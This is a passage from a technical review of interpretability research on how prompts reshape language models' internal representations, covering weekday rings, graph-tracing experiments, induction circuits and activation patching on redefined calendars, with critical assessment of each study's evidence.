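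Agreement between models correlated more strongly with ability than with size. The researchers compared the displacements in other models with those in Qwen2.5-32B, using two measures of similarity. The first, kernel alignment (CKA), had a correlation of 0.78 with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but only 0.31 with its number of weights, which is not statistically significant. The second, which compared the main directions in which the displacements varied, had correlations of 0.81 with the test score and 0.67 with size.

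These correlations rest on only 16 models, because the Pythia family had no MMLU scores. Five of the 16 belong to the reference model's own family, and Mistral compressed three others from a single parent model. The researchers note that more capable models may also have had better training data. The result is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that becoming more capable causes models to share a geometry.

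### How relations can survive when every concept moves

A shift common to all the words leaves the distances between them unchanged, as with the weekday ring. Movements particular to each word may also change those distances little. For example, two words might start 10 units apart, then both move 8 units in a common direction and 3 units each in a direction of their own, with all these directions at right angles to one another and to the line between the words. Each word has then moved 8.5 units, but the distance between them has grown only to √(100 + 9 + 9), or 10.9. If the distances between other pairs grow by a similar proportion, the rank order of the distances stays the same and RSA shows no change. If the 3-unit movements are instead towards each other, the distance falls to 4, although each word has still moved 8.5 units.

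The lengths and angles of the displacements are therefore compatible with either outcome. The paper's discussion nonetheless says that concepts are stable because their relations remain consistent. Its evidence is a CKA above 0.7 for most pairs of models at most depths. That compares different models in the same context, so it doesn't test whether the relations stay consistent when the context changes.

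In an earlier paper, *The Representational Geometry of Number*, the same researchers (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared how numbers are represented in different contexts within one model. They ran sentences through BERT, GPT-2 and two versions of Qwen2.5. The sentences used the numbers 1 to 9 for counting, comparison, arithmetic or ordering, or mentioned whether a number is odd or prime. They averaged the activations for each number in each task, then used Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one task's set of points to fit another's as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled which number was which. With so few points in so many dimensions, even a shuffled set fits fairly well, so the comparison with shuffling is more informative than the small mismatch alone.

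The representations of the numbers occupied largely different dimensions in different tasks. In the version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics, the main dimensions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variance in another. For the closest pair of tasks, naming the next number and naming the previous one, the figure was 36 to 42%. A separate method, based on matching linear combinations, gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between most tasks. Such correlations can easily be high when there are few items, so the Procrustes result is stronger evidence.

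This directly supports the relations claim, because a number's representation moves to other dimensions while its relations to the other numbers largely persist. But the evidence covers only nine concepts with an unusually strong order, in sentences that never contradict that order. The fit was also worse for the questions about odd and prime numbers, which depend on properties other than size and are where one would most expect 3 to resemble 5 more than 4.

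A weaker version of the relations claim might hold more widely, in which a concept keeps its nearest neighbours across contexts while its distances to everything change. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise as activations get wider relative to the number of items, even when the activations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement in overall geometry between vision and language models disappeared. The models still agreed about which items are nearest neighbours, but not about the distances to those neighbours. The paper compared models rather than contexts, but the same distinction between neighbours and distances applies.

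### Change over the course of a text

Context also accumulates as a model processes a long text, so later activations reflect more of it. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) found that, in two models, activations late in a text vary in more dimensions than early ones. The activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 500 random vectors would account for about 12%, so most of the 80% reflects real continuity from token to token.

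Lubana and colleagues mainly criticized the sparse autoencoder, which Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday ring. It breaks up the activation at each token separately. Lubana and colleagues show that its training objective amounts to assuming that the concepts at one token are independent of those at the others, and that the number of concepts in an activation doesn't grow with context. If activations vary locally in more dimensions than the autoencoder has active parts, it describes neighbouring points with different sets of parts and breaks a continuous shape into pieces.

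To recover what such a tool misses, they built an alternative that splits each activation into a component predictable from earlier tokens and a new component. In Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations about as accurately as standard autoencoders, so the usual accuracy score does not detect the loss. The difference appeared when they separated slow changes in the activations from fast ones. The autoencoders' output had a similarity score (CKA) of about 0.36 with the slow changes and 0.54 with the fast ones, compared with 0.75 and 0.18 for the predictable component.

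The slow changes carry information about the text as a whole. In stories, the predictable component grouped tokens by event, while the autoencoders mostly grouped them by word. In "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb. The predictable component matched this reading, while the autoencoders' output matched the misleading one in which "old" describes "man". In conversations, only the predictable component cleanly separated the user's words from the assistant's.

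Part of this advantage is built into the method. The predictable component is a weighted average over earlier tokens, so neighbouring tokens share much of it and it tends to change smoothly. Averaging could also explain why the component reproduces the layout of a grid from a walk through the grid's words, since averaging each item with its neighbours is enough to produce a grid. There was some causal evidence, because replacing the component changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words in the grid, while none of the other methods worked. But the criticism of autoencoders doesn't depend on the alternative being right. A tool that mostly captures the current word will find similar parts for "Monday" in many texts, and could make the place claim look better supported than it is.

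*Meandering on Manifolds*, a research post from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a more intuitive picture of position changing within a fixed structure. Goodfire recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of each sentence in short stories and fitted a curved surface on which emotions are arranged regularly. As the mood of a story changed, the activations moved across the surface. But Goodfire fitted the surface to activations from the stories, so finding that the paths lie on it doesn't test whether the surface stays the same.

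### Straighter paths through activation space

The activations at successive tokens can be treated as a path, whose shape may indicate how predictable the text is to the model. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how sharply this path turns. For the activations *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ at three successive tokens, the curvature is the angle between the step *x*₂ − *x*₁ and the step *x*₃ − *x*₂. It is 0 degrees if the path is straight and 90 degrees if it turns at a right angle. Three unrelated activations, all equally far apart, form an equilateral triangle, which gives a curvature of 120 degrees. "Straightening" at a layer is the average curvature at the first layer minus the average at that layer.

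In Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers, straightening on 600 narrative passages peaked between layers 15 and 25. It was much weaker when the researchers shuffled the tokens. One hypothesis is that a straight path makes the next activation easier to predict, because the model can continue in the same direction. The path became less straight in the last layers, perhaps because those layers convert activations into scores for particular words.

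Context also had an effect within a single prompt. The researchers gave the model random walks through a grid of 36 words and inserted short new walks either early or late. The model's path through the new walks was about 0.75 standard deviations straighter when they came late. Including the same short walk once before made no measurable difference, so copying an earlier occurrence doesn't explain the effect. The effect also appeared when each grid point stood for four related words and the new walk included word pairs that the model hadn't seen together.

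Straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid next words, but this compares averages at only five context lengths, and any two quantities that grow steadily with context would correlate strongly. Straightening still bears on the relations claim, because the angle at a point depends on the relative distances among the three activations, so a change in the angle means those distances have changed. Earlier context can therefore rearrange the activations of successive words as well as shift them all together. However, these activations also carry information about position and preceding words, so the concepts themselves may not have changed.

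Few-shot prompts, which give several solved examples before a new question, do not follow this pattern. In one task, each example gave a country after "Q:" and its capital after "A:". With more examples, the path through the line break and "A:" became steadily straighter. The path through the question became less straight after the first example and then stayed about the same, while the path through the answer did not change significantly. In a set of riddles, the path through the list of choices became straighter, but the path through the answer became less straight.

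The difference makes sense if straightening accompanies the continuation of a sequence. After several examples, the formatting is highly predictable, but the previous countries don't make it predictable that Latvia comes next. To get from Latvia to Riga, the model has to relate a country to its capital, and continuing in the direction of the previous tokens wouldn't help. Hosseini and colleagues propose that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context. The flat result for capitals is weak evidence by itself, because the measure uses three successive activations and the answers are only one or two tokens long. But in the country task, they analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly, so its success didn't require a progressively straighter path to the answer. They tested only the Gemma 2 family. They also didn't intervene on the paths, so even in stories and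 grids, straightening could be a by-product of good prediction.

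## New relations learned from examples in the prompt

Ordinary contexts mostly bring out relations between words that a model already learned in training. Park and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a prompt gives familiar words relations that nothing in training suggests. In their example, a model that reads about a new product called "strawberry" should stop representing the word as the name of a fruit. They designed a task called graph tracing so that they could control the relations completely.

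### Graph tracing

In the main version, the researchers placed sixteen common words, such as "apple", "bird", "milk" and "opera", at random on a four-by-four grid. Two words are neighbours if they are next to each other horizontally or vertically. They then generated a random walk, which starts at one word, moves to a random neighbour at each step and records every word it visits. The prompt contains only this record, for example "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", with no mention of the grid, and can run to 1,400 words.

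After each word, the model predicts the next one. Its accuracy is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours. If "apple" has two neighbours, "bird" and "house", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its accuracy after "apple" is 0.8. The researchers also used honeycomb patterns and rings. For the rings, the prompt was a series of random neighbouring pairs instead of a continuous walk.

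To find the geometry, they averaged each word's activations at a given layer over the last 50 tokens of the prompt. Those 50 tokens can easily leave out a word, so they ran one prompt starting from each word. They then plotted the averages on the first two principal components and calculated the Dirichlet energy, which is low when linked words lie close together.

As the walk got longer, the grid appeared in the plot for layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B. In one of the ring experiments, "apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides of the ring. At layer 6 they were still close together, as one would expect for two fruits, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other. A smaller Llama model, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

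The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make valid predictions, but the order of events is weak evidence for this. Attention could bring the activations of neighbours together after the model has processed only a few pairs, while the output probabilities change only once the evidence for those pairs outweighs the model's other predictions. The geometry would then appear before the rise in accuracy without causing it.

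Park and colleagues also considered whether the model could simply be copying. They calculated the accuracy of an ideal copier that always predicts correctly after any word it has met before and never otherwise. If the prompt draws from *n* words at random, the chance that a given word has appeared within *l* tokens is

1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*l*

For sixteen words this is already 0.96 after 50 tokens, while the model needs about 1,000 tokens to reach 0.90. On a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25, the model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. Neither the ideal copier nor a version that needs each word to appear twice produced such a curve. On honeycombs of 48 to 286 words, the model generally did worse than both.

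This rules out perfect copying after one or two examples, but not copying that starts weak and strengthens as the same pairs recur, which could also produce a slow rise followed by a fast one. Park and colleagues suggest another explanation for the turning point, which came later on larger graphs and followed a power law. If links are added to a set of points one at a time, a large connected cluster forms quite suddenly. The model's accuracy might improve when the links it has processed form such a cluster. They call the analogy loose because testing it would require graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100.

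### A reordered week

The sixteen words had no obvious order before the experiment, so the new layout had little to compete with, but weekdays already have an order. Park and colleagues shuffled the weekdays, placed them on a new ring and gave the model random pairs of new neighbours. At layer 21, the ordinary ring still appeared in the first two principal components, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. Lines drawn between new neighbours crossed to form a star when plotted on the first two components and formed a ring on the third and fourth.

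The model's predictions changed more than the first plot suggests. At first, the model gave most weight to each day's ordinary neighbours. That preference fell quickly as the prompt supplied pairs that didn't fit the calendar, then more slowly as the new neighbours gained probability. With enough pairs, the model followed the new order well. The energy measured against the new ring also fell, but only in the third and fourth components.

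So the pretrained structure remained, and the context added a second structure alongside it. The claim that context preserves the distances among concepts is wrong for the activations as a whole but right for the two components along which the activations vary most.

### Induction circuits

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi argued that an induction circuit is enough for the model to do the task without a grid. The circuit combines two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the current activation, so after "apple bird" the activation at "bird" includes a trace of "apple". When "apple" appears again, an induction head attends to positions with that trace, such as "bird", and raises the probability that "bird" comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) summarised the rule in *In-context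 Learning and Induction Heads* as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

On a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so copying any of those words when "apple" appears again always gives a valid next step. Once several different words have followed "apple", the circuit can spread probability among them, which looks like knowledge of the local layout.

Arditi first identified the relevant heads by giving Llama 3.1 8B a random sequence of 32 tokens twice in a row. He ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how much they attended to the preceding token, and separately by how much they attended to the token that had followed the current token in the first copy of the sequence. He then set the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero while the model did the grid task.

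| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Guessing among the sixteen words would score about 0.19, because a word on this grid has three neighbours on average. Removing about 3% of the heads therefore eliminates most of what the model has learned from the prompt, and the comparison with removing random heads shows that general damage isn't the reason. As the walk continued, accuracy still rose without the induction heads but stopped rising without the previous-token heads.

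The ablations don't establish the conference abstract's stronger claim that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance, because an accuracy of 0.40 is still twice chance. Weaker induction heads outside the top 32 might account for the remaining performance, or the model might use some other method.

When Arditi removed the top 32 previous-token heads, the grid lost its spatial organisation. Removing the top 32 induction heads left the grid visible in the plot, even though accuracy fell to 0.40. A visible grid is therefore not enough for accurate predictions, but it may still be useful, since the induction heads might be the part of the model that uses it.

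### How mixing neighbours produces the layout

Arditi attributes the grid to previous-token heads, which mix the previous word's activation into each word's activation. On a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so the activation for "apple", averaged over many occurrences, contains a blend of its neighbours' activations.

A ring of four words illustrates why one round of this is enough to draw the graph. Put "apple", "bird", "milk" and "sand" on the ring in that order, and let their starting activations be four mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, called *a*, *b*, *m* and *s*. Every pair has a squared distance of 2, so there is no ring yet. Then add to each vector the average of its two neighbours:

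- apple becomes *a* + (*b* + *s*)/2
- bird becomes *b* + (*a* + *m*)/2
- milk becomes *m* + (*b* + *s*)/2
- sand becomes *s* + (*a* + *m*)/2

The difference between "apple" and "bird" is now (*a* − *b* + *s* − *m*)/2. It has four perpendicular parts, each of length ½, so the squared distance is 4 × ¼ = 1. "Apple" and "milk" have the same two neighbours, so the same average was added to both and cancels in their difference. That difference is still *a* − *m*, with a squared distance of 2. The four words therefore form a square, with sides of squared length 1 and diagonals of squared length 2. Adding the averages moved neighbours closer, because each now contains part of the other, and left opposites the same distance apart.

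The same arithmetic suggests that weak mixing could produce the measured geometry. For a ring of sixteen unrelated words, the normalised energy used by Kowalyshyn and colleagues starts at 1.07. Adding the full average of the two neighbours to each word's representation lowers it to 0.40. Adding about a quarter of that average lowers it to 0.83, the value they found in Llama after 1,400 tokens. This is again only an illustration, since real words don't start out equally far apart, but it means that the measured energy doesn't require a mechanism more elaborate than mixing.

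Arditi also found some direct evidence by plotting 200 individual activations instead of the averages. The activations for "math" depended on the preceding word. They tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math" after "plane", and between those for "egg" and "math" after "egg".

Arditi acknowledges a weak point in this explanation. Before adding the previous word's activation, an attention head passes it through a matrix that keeps only a small number of dimensions and can change their direction. In the four-word ring, if the heads wrote the neighbours' average into entirely new directions, the squared distance between neighbours would rise to 3, while the squared distance between opposite words would stay at 2. Opposite words would then be closer together than neighbours, and the plot would no longer show the ring correctly. Mixing therefore works only if the heads preserve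 some of the original directions. The in-between positions of the "math" activations suggest that they do, at least in the plane of the plot.

Arditi tested only the four-by-four grid. The ring prompts were made of random pairs of neighbours, so the second word of each pair followed a neighbour, but the first followed an unrelated pair. Mixing should still work on the rings, though less strongly, because unrelated words on average contribute about the same amount to every activation, and centring removes that shared contribution.

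Mixing could plausibly explain the weekday result too. Suppose the new order places days that are three apart in the ordinary week next to each other, and the heads add half of the neighbours' average to each day's representation. This would shrink the ordinary ring to 55% of its size but leave the days in their usual order around it. In other directions, where the days had no particular arrangement, mixing would favour the new ring. If the ordinary ring was large enough initially, it would still fill the first two components and the new ring would appear in the next ones, as Park and colleagues observed. Removing the previous-token heads in the weekday experiment would test this explanation, but nobody has reported doing so.

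### Why the grid takes so long to appear

The grid takes hundreds of tokens to become visible, which a single round of mixing doesn't fully explain. Previous-token heads work from the second word of the prompt, so mixing alone should reveal the grid almost as soon as every word has appeared with its neighbours. The averaging can't explain the delay either, because the window stays at 50 tokens however long the prompt gets. Arditi leaves the question open and points to earlier theoretical work for a possible answer.

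That work is *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, by Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025). Yang and Tanaka also co-wrote the original graph-tracing paper. All three assume that attention at each word is a blend of attention to earlier occurrences of the same word, to its neighbours in the graph, to all words, and to the first token. In Llama 3.1 8B, these four components accounted for more than 70% of the attention connections.

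Under this assumption, the activation for each word within a layer settles towards a fixed value as the context grows, because attention averages over more and more earlier occurrences. This would help explain why the grid emerges slowly. Each successive layer also repeats the averaging over neighbours, which shrinks differences between linked words more than differences that change gradually across the graph. In a very deep model with a very long prompt, only the gradual differences would remain, and these are what a standard drawing of the graph shows.

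The theory also explains why the plotted grid is wide in the middle and compressed at the edges. Park and colleagues attributed this shape to the walk visiting the central words more often. Yang and colleagues derive it from the averaging itself, which gives more weight to frequently visited words, and the grid they predict closely resembles the one plotted from the model.

They tested another prediction by making the walk jump to a random word 1% of the time. Such jumps add sharp differences that averaging should remove. With a long enough context, the model stopped predicting invalid steps, even though the prompt still contained them. A copying mechanism that favours frequent pairs would do the same, so the result fits both the averaging and copying accounts.

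The ordinary weekday ring still filled the first two components at layer 21, although the theory predicts that repeated averaging should suppress it because it changes sharply between new neighbours. Yang and colleagues give this suppression as the reason that words lose their original meanings in graph tracing. Their theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many layers, and the simplified model in the main proof has no residual stream to carry the original activation forward. A real model processing a prompt can evidently stop well short of that limit.

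Park and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply to Arditi. Before Arditi wrote, Yang and colleagues had already moved a long way towards his position. The original paper proposed that the model searches for the right structure through an internal process that minimises energy. Yang and colleagues argue that falling energy "is not the fundamental cause" and that both the low energy and the layout result from averaging over neighbours.

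### Whether the model uses the layout

Even if the layout is a by-product, it can still affect the output. Park and colleagues had already found that moving an activation within the first few components changed many predictions. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tried to reconcile this finding with the evidence for induction circuits.

Ransome reproduced the grid and then tested whether it always occupies the same directions in activation space. Across ten walks with the same words in the same places, the directions were approximately the same. When the same words were in different places, the directions barely overlapped. If the model had a general-purpose grid that could fit any set of words, we might expect it to use the same directions each time. Ransome hadn't expected the result and credits Arditi with the explanation that if the activation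 for "apple" contains information about its neighbours, giving the word new neighbours changes the activation.

Next, Ransome removed the grid from the activations by deleting a three-dimensional subspace, formed by combining the directions from the ten walks. This lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%. Removing the top 32 "copy heads" lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing both the heads and the subspace lowered it to 20%, barely above chance (18.8%). Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute to performance.

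Ransome wrongly attributes the loss of both accuracy and geometry in the earlier work to the removal of induction heads. In Arditi's experiments, the geometry disappeared only when he removed the previous-token heads. The accuracies suggest that Ransome's copy heads are also previous-token heads.

The 20-point drop is evidence that the subspace matters for the model's predictions, but the grid may not be the reason. The directions that separate the sixteen words on a plot also help identify each word, and a model with less information about the current word will predict the next one less accurately. The random subspace is a weak control because three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain very little information of any kind. A better control would delete three dimensions that separate the words equally well without forming a grid.

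In an induction circuit, the induction head uses the trace of the previous word to find the right position. According to the mixing account, the same trace creates the grid. Deleting the trace could therefore disrupt copying even if no part of the model uses the grid as a map. This makes it harder to classify the grid as either a by-product or a mechanism, because its geometry may be the visible average of information that copying needs.

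### Two graphs at once

Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that language models both copy local transitions from the prompt and infer its underlying structure. They interleaved segments from a grid walk and a ring walk over the same sixteen words. When the prompt contained equal amounts of each, both the grid and the ring appeared in the activations, in different sets of components. They reason that copying alone would have produced a single blend of the two.

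However, mixing can still produce two separate, recognisable layouts. Each word's representation would be averaged with those of some grid neighbours and some ring neighbours. If the researchers assigned words to places on the grid and the ring independently, a gradual change across the grid would be mostly unrelated to a gradual change around the ring, and averaging would strengthen both. The two patterns needn't interfere in a space with thousands of dimensions.

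The patching experiments by Kowalyshyn and colleagues have a similar problem. They replaced the final activation in a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt that ended in the same word. This transferred 60% of the preference for grid neighbours at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30. By layer 26, the patch also made the model favour valid grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt. They take this as a sign that the model does more than repeat the transitions in its context.

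But the activation came from the grid prompt, where those pairs had almost certainly appeared. The grid has 24 links, and a walk of 1,400 steps crosses each about 58 times on average. By layer 30 of 32, the activation may already contain candidates for the next word copied from that prompt. To rule out copying, the researchers would have to leave a link out of the prompt that supplies the activation and find that the model still predicts that link.

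They also found that the model needed more context to learn the grid than the ring, and interpreted this as a bias against complex structures. A copying circuit could also need more context for the grid if it only works after a pair has appeared several times. A walk on the grid can make 48 different moves, counting both directions, compared with 32 on the ring, so each pair appears less often.

### What remains of the claim to new meaning

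Park and colleagues connect their results to a theory in philosophy and cognitive science that a word's meaning is its role in inferences and relations. On this view, giving "apple" new neighbours gives it a new role. They also note that after people view random walks through a graph of images, brain scans show a structured representation of the graph in the hippocampal-entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory and navigation. But if one round of averaging can reproduce a graph's structure, brains and language models can form similar representations by different means.

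Several researchers have reproduced the grid, so the observation is secure. A prompt with no instructions can rearrange the distances among a model's representations of familiar words, which means at least the strict form of the relations claim is false for these prompts. Part of the new arrangement, or information closely tied to it, also affects which word the model predicts next.

The evidence that models can learn new meanings this way is much weaker. If "strawberry" is the name of a new phone, a reader can infer that it has a battery and isn't edible. In graph tracing, "apple" only gains a few words that may come next, and a circuit that copies pairs can reproduce those without representing the rest of the graph. Lepori and colleagues found that models struggle to use these layouts for anything else. Even in the weekday experiment, "Monday" kept its ordinary meaning, so the model is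 better described as adding a temporary relation than as replacing that meaning.

Learning from examples in general involves more than recalling which word followed which. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on the same 100 billion tokens of text. One was a standard model, one had gained layers during training by duplicating existing ones, and one applied some of its layers twice. The predictions of the latter two improved more as the text went on. These models also depended more on induction heads, and removing those heads reduced their ability to learn from worked examples more than it did in the standard model. But another kind of head, which passes on information about the task the examples demonstrate, remained important.

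Graph tracing can't easily separate learning the links between words from simply mixing each word with the previous one, because linked words always appear next to each other in the prompt. Putting filler words between the steps of the walk would keep the links but break the adjacency. If the grid still formed, simple mixing with the previous word couldn't be the reason.

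## New relations stated as a rule

In graph tracing, the model has to infer relations from the order in which words appear, but a prompt can also state them directly. *Context Is King*, a July 2026 preprint by Elad David and Max Fomin of the company Zenity, tests what happens when such a statement contradicts an order the model learned in training. It concludes that the stated order overrides the learned one in capable models, and that these models use the stated order to answer questions. The evidence for the first claim is good, at least for activations at the end of the prompt, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

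### The redefined week

The researchers told each model that it was working in a redefined calendar where the normal order didn't apply, and then gave the days in a scrambled order. One version used a numbered list, then repeated the order on a single line with arrows that led back to the first day. Another used a separate line for each pair of consecutive days, stating for example that Monday comes immediately after Wednesday. Neither version included worked examples. The prompt ended with a question such as "What is 3 steps after Monday?"

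For each day, they asked about one to six steps in six wordings and averaged the activations at the last token before the answer. They used RSA to compare the distances among the seven averages with the imposed order and with the usual order. The table gives the mean scores over ten scrambled orders.

| Model | Imposed order, days | Imposed order, months | Usual order, days | Usual order, months |
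|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

For clock hours, Gemma-31B scored 0.82 on the imposed order and −0.05 on the usual one. Without any redefinition, the usual rings of days, months and hours score roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The main finding is the high scores for the imposed order, because the near-zero scores for the usual order add little, for the reason given earlier. The high scores vary somewhat between runs. For days, Qwen-27B scored 0.67 here but 0.80 at the same layer in the paper's sweep of all layers.

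David and Fomin's scores depend on model family as well as size, although they say that the imposed order wins cleanly only in larger models. Even Gemma-E2B, with about 2 billion weights, clearly favours the imposed order of days. The three smaller Gemma models score about the same on months, and only the largest does better. In the Qwen family, the 9B model does worse on days than the 4B model and keeps the usual ring. Llama 3.1 8B scores just 0.08 on the imposed order. Instruction tuning can't be the source of the effect, because the base version of Gemma-31B scored 0.62 on months and 0.67 on signs of the zodiac.

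Several smaller models also have clearly positive scores for both the usual and the imposed order of the months. A ring that followed only the imposed order would average near zero on the usual order, so these models probably represent a mixture of the two.

### Words with no usual order

The same kind of rule works on everyday nouns such as "apple", "river" and "chair", which have no order to unlearn. In a closed ring, the last and first words are about as far apart as neighbours typically are, so the ratio of the two distances is about 1. In Gemma-31B, the ratio was 2.7 for a numbered list and fell to 1.06 when the prompt also said that the last word leads back to the first. With one link per line, it fell from 3.3 to 1.1. The model can't have retrieved this ring from training, so it must have built it from the prompt.

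A rule can also arrange concepts in a two-dimensional layout. Qwen-27B represents nine keys from a standard keyboard roughly by their positions (RSA 0.53). When a prompt redefined which keys were to the right of or below others, RSA was 0.78 for the new layout and 0.09 for the standard one. In Gemma-31B, RSA for the new layout was only 0.42, so rules impose grids less reliably than rings.

### Order in the calendar or order in the list

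A model might score well on the imposed order without representing a calendar. The prompt lists the days in that order, so the activations may only reflect each day's place in the list. If the distance between two days equalled the number of places between them in the list, those distances would have an RSA of 0.62 with the seven-day ring.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Zhou gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", asked about one of the people, and read the activation at the last token. The activations grouped by where the fact about that person came in the list. In lists of four facts with new names, the person explained none of the variation between questions, while the fact's place explained 66% of it in Qwen2.5-7B, 49% in Llama 3.1 8B and 29% in Gemma-3-4B.

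Zhou also tested whether this information affects answers. For each pair of places in the list, Zhou averaged the change in activation when the question switched from the fact in one place to the fact in the other, then added that average to the activation for a question about an unfamiliar list. This made Qwen answer from the intended fact 84% of the time, Gemma 54% and Llama 36%. Adding random vectors almost never did. When one fact had two subjects, the vector for the fact's place in the list worked, not the one for the name's place.

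Zhou didn't test redefined calendars, but the finding suggests that the activation at the end of a question about Monday could mean something like "the second item". David and Fomin argue against this explanation for their own results, because the first and last days are close together in activation space despite being at opposite ends of the list. But the line with the arrows puts the first day directly after the last one, which weakens their argument.

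A further test gives stronger evidence that the stated relation affects Gemma-31B beyond the order of the words. When the prompt only named the first and last days together, the ring stayed open, with a ratio of 2.19. When it stated their link using position numbers, without putting the two names side by side, the ratio fell to 1.47. Stating the link by name reduced it to 1.09. In Qwen-27B, linking the days by position made almost no difference. Even when the prompt stated the link by name, a straight line fit Qwen's weekdays slightly better than a ring, so its score of 0.67 could mostly reflect list position.

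Giving the links, such as "Monday is immediately followed by Saturday", in random order would help to separate the two explanations, because the order of mention would no longer match the imposed week. The version with one link per line still gives them in the imposed order.

### From a ring to a tree

In a different test of whether context can change the structure itself, the researchers declared some weekdays to be the parents of others. This creates a family tree, which can't be made by reordering a ring. The seven days fill a complete binary tree, with one at the root, two below it and four below those. The researchers then used RSA to measure whether days at the same depth were close together.

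With a declared cycle, the days matched the imposed ring at 0.72 in Gemma-31B and 0.71 in Qwen-27B. With a declared tree, they matched the depth pattern at 0.67 and 0.68, and the ring was gone. The arrangement also became flatter, as shown by its effective dimension:

effective dimension = (Σ *λ*ᵢ)² / Σ *λ*ᵢ²

Here *λ*ᵢ is the variance along the *i*th principal component. If the variance is spread evenly over only *n* components, the effective dimension is *n*. In Gemma, the effective dimension was 4.0 for the cycle and 1.8 for the tree. In Qwen, it was 3.8 for the cycle and 2.1 for the tree. A flat circle would have a value of 2, so the imposed rings vary considerably in directions that a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

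Stating that the concepts form a line changed their arrangement less reliably. The arrangement's effective dimension was 1.5 in Gemma but 2.7 in Qwen, where the ring opened only partly.

A test that looks for loops without assuming any order of the items gave further evidence that the two structures differ. In Gemma-31B, a cycle of arbitrary words produced a loop 11.5 times as persistent as the strongest loop among random points, compared with 2.0 times for a tree. In Qwen-27B, the tree's ratio was 4.7, so the test separated the two structures less clearly.

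The change away from a ring is real, but the depth scores are weak evidence for a tree. If the template is the difference in depth between two items, a model that only separated the four days without children from the three with children would score 0.79 on the weekday tree, higher than either model scored. On a tree of 31 arbitrary words with four levels below the root, the same split would score 0.65, compared with 0.73 for Gemma and 0.63 for Qwen. A model could make this split without representing the branches, because the words without children are the ones that never appear before "is the parent of".

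Shuffling the statements so that siblings no longer appeared together barely changed the depth scores, so order of mention is an unlikely explanation for them. The representations also showed some sign of the tree's branches. In all twelve comparisons, two words were closer when the rule made them siblings than when it didn't, and words at the bottom of the tree were farther apart the further back their common ancestor was. But part of this closeness disappeared when siblings were no longer listed together, and parents and children were the farthest pairs, even though a tree links them directly. David and Fomin do not claim that the model represents the tree faithfully.

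The experiment with the large tree also supports the relations claim in one respect. Across 36 types of question, the question accounted for 97% of the variance in the positions of the words' representations, but their arrangement relative to one another remained fairly similar. Changing the question mainly moves the representations as a group, rather than rearranging them as a change of rule does.

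### Swapping one day for another

To test whether the models use the imposed order, the researchers used activation patching at the day's name. For example, the week might be redefined as Wednesday, Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, with a question about which day comes one step after Monday. If the researchers replace the activation at "Monday" with the one for Thursday, a model that applies the new order to the inserted day outputs "Tuesday", and one that applies the ordinary calendar outputs "Friday".

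The test covered all 42 ordered pairs of different days in each of two scrambled weeks. In Gemma-31B, the answer was always the inserted day's successor in the imposed order. When the prompt gave the natural order, the answer was always the inserted day's ordinary successor. In each case, the successor under the other order appeared only about as often as expected by chance, one time in seven. Among questions that the model answered correctly with both step counts, replacing the number of steps in the question also changed the answer as expected in every case for Gemma-31B and 96% of cases for Qwen-27B.

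Gemma-12B and Qwen-27B also scored 100% on the day-swapping test under both orders. The smaller models gave uneven results, even at the layer where each replacement worked best. Gemma-E2B followed the inserted day 90% of the time under the imposed order but never under the natural one. Qwen-9B followed it 89% of the time under the imposed order and always under the natural one. In these smaller models, the replacement worked only in early layers, where it is much like changing the word in the question.

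### Computation or lookup

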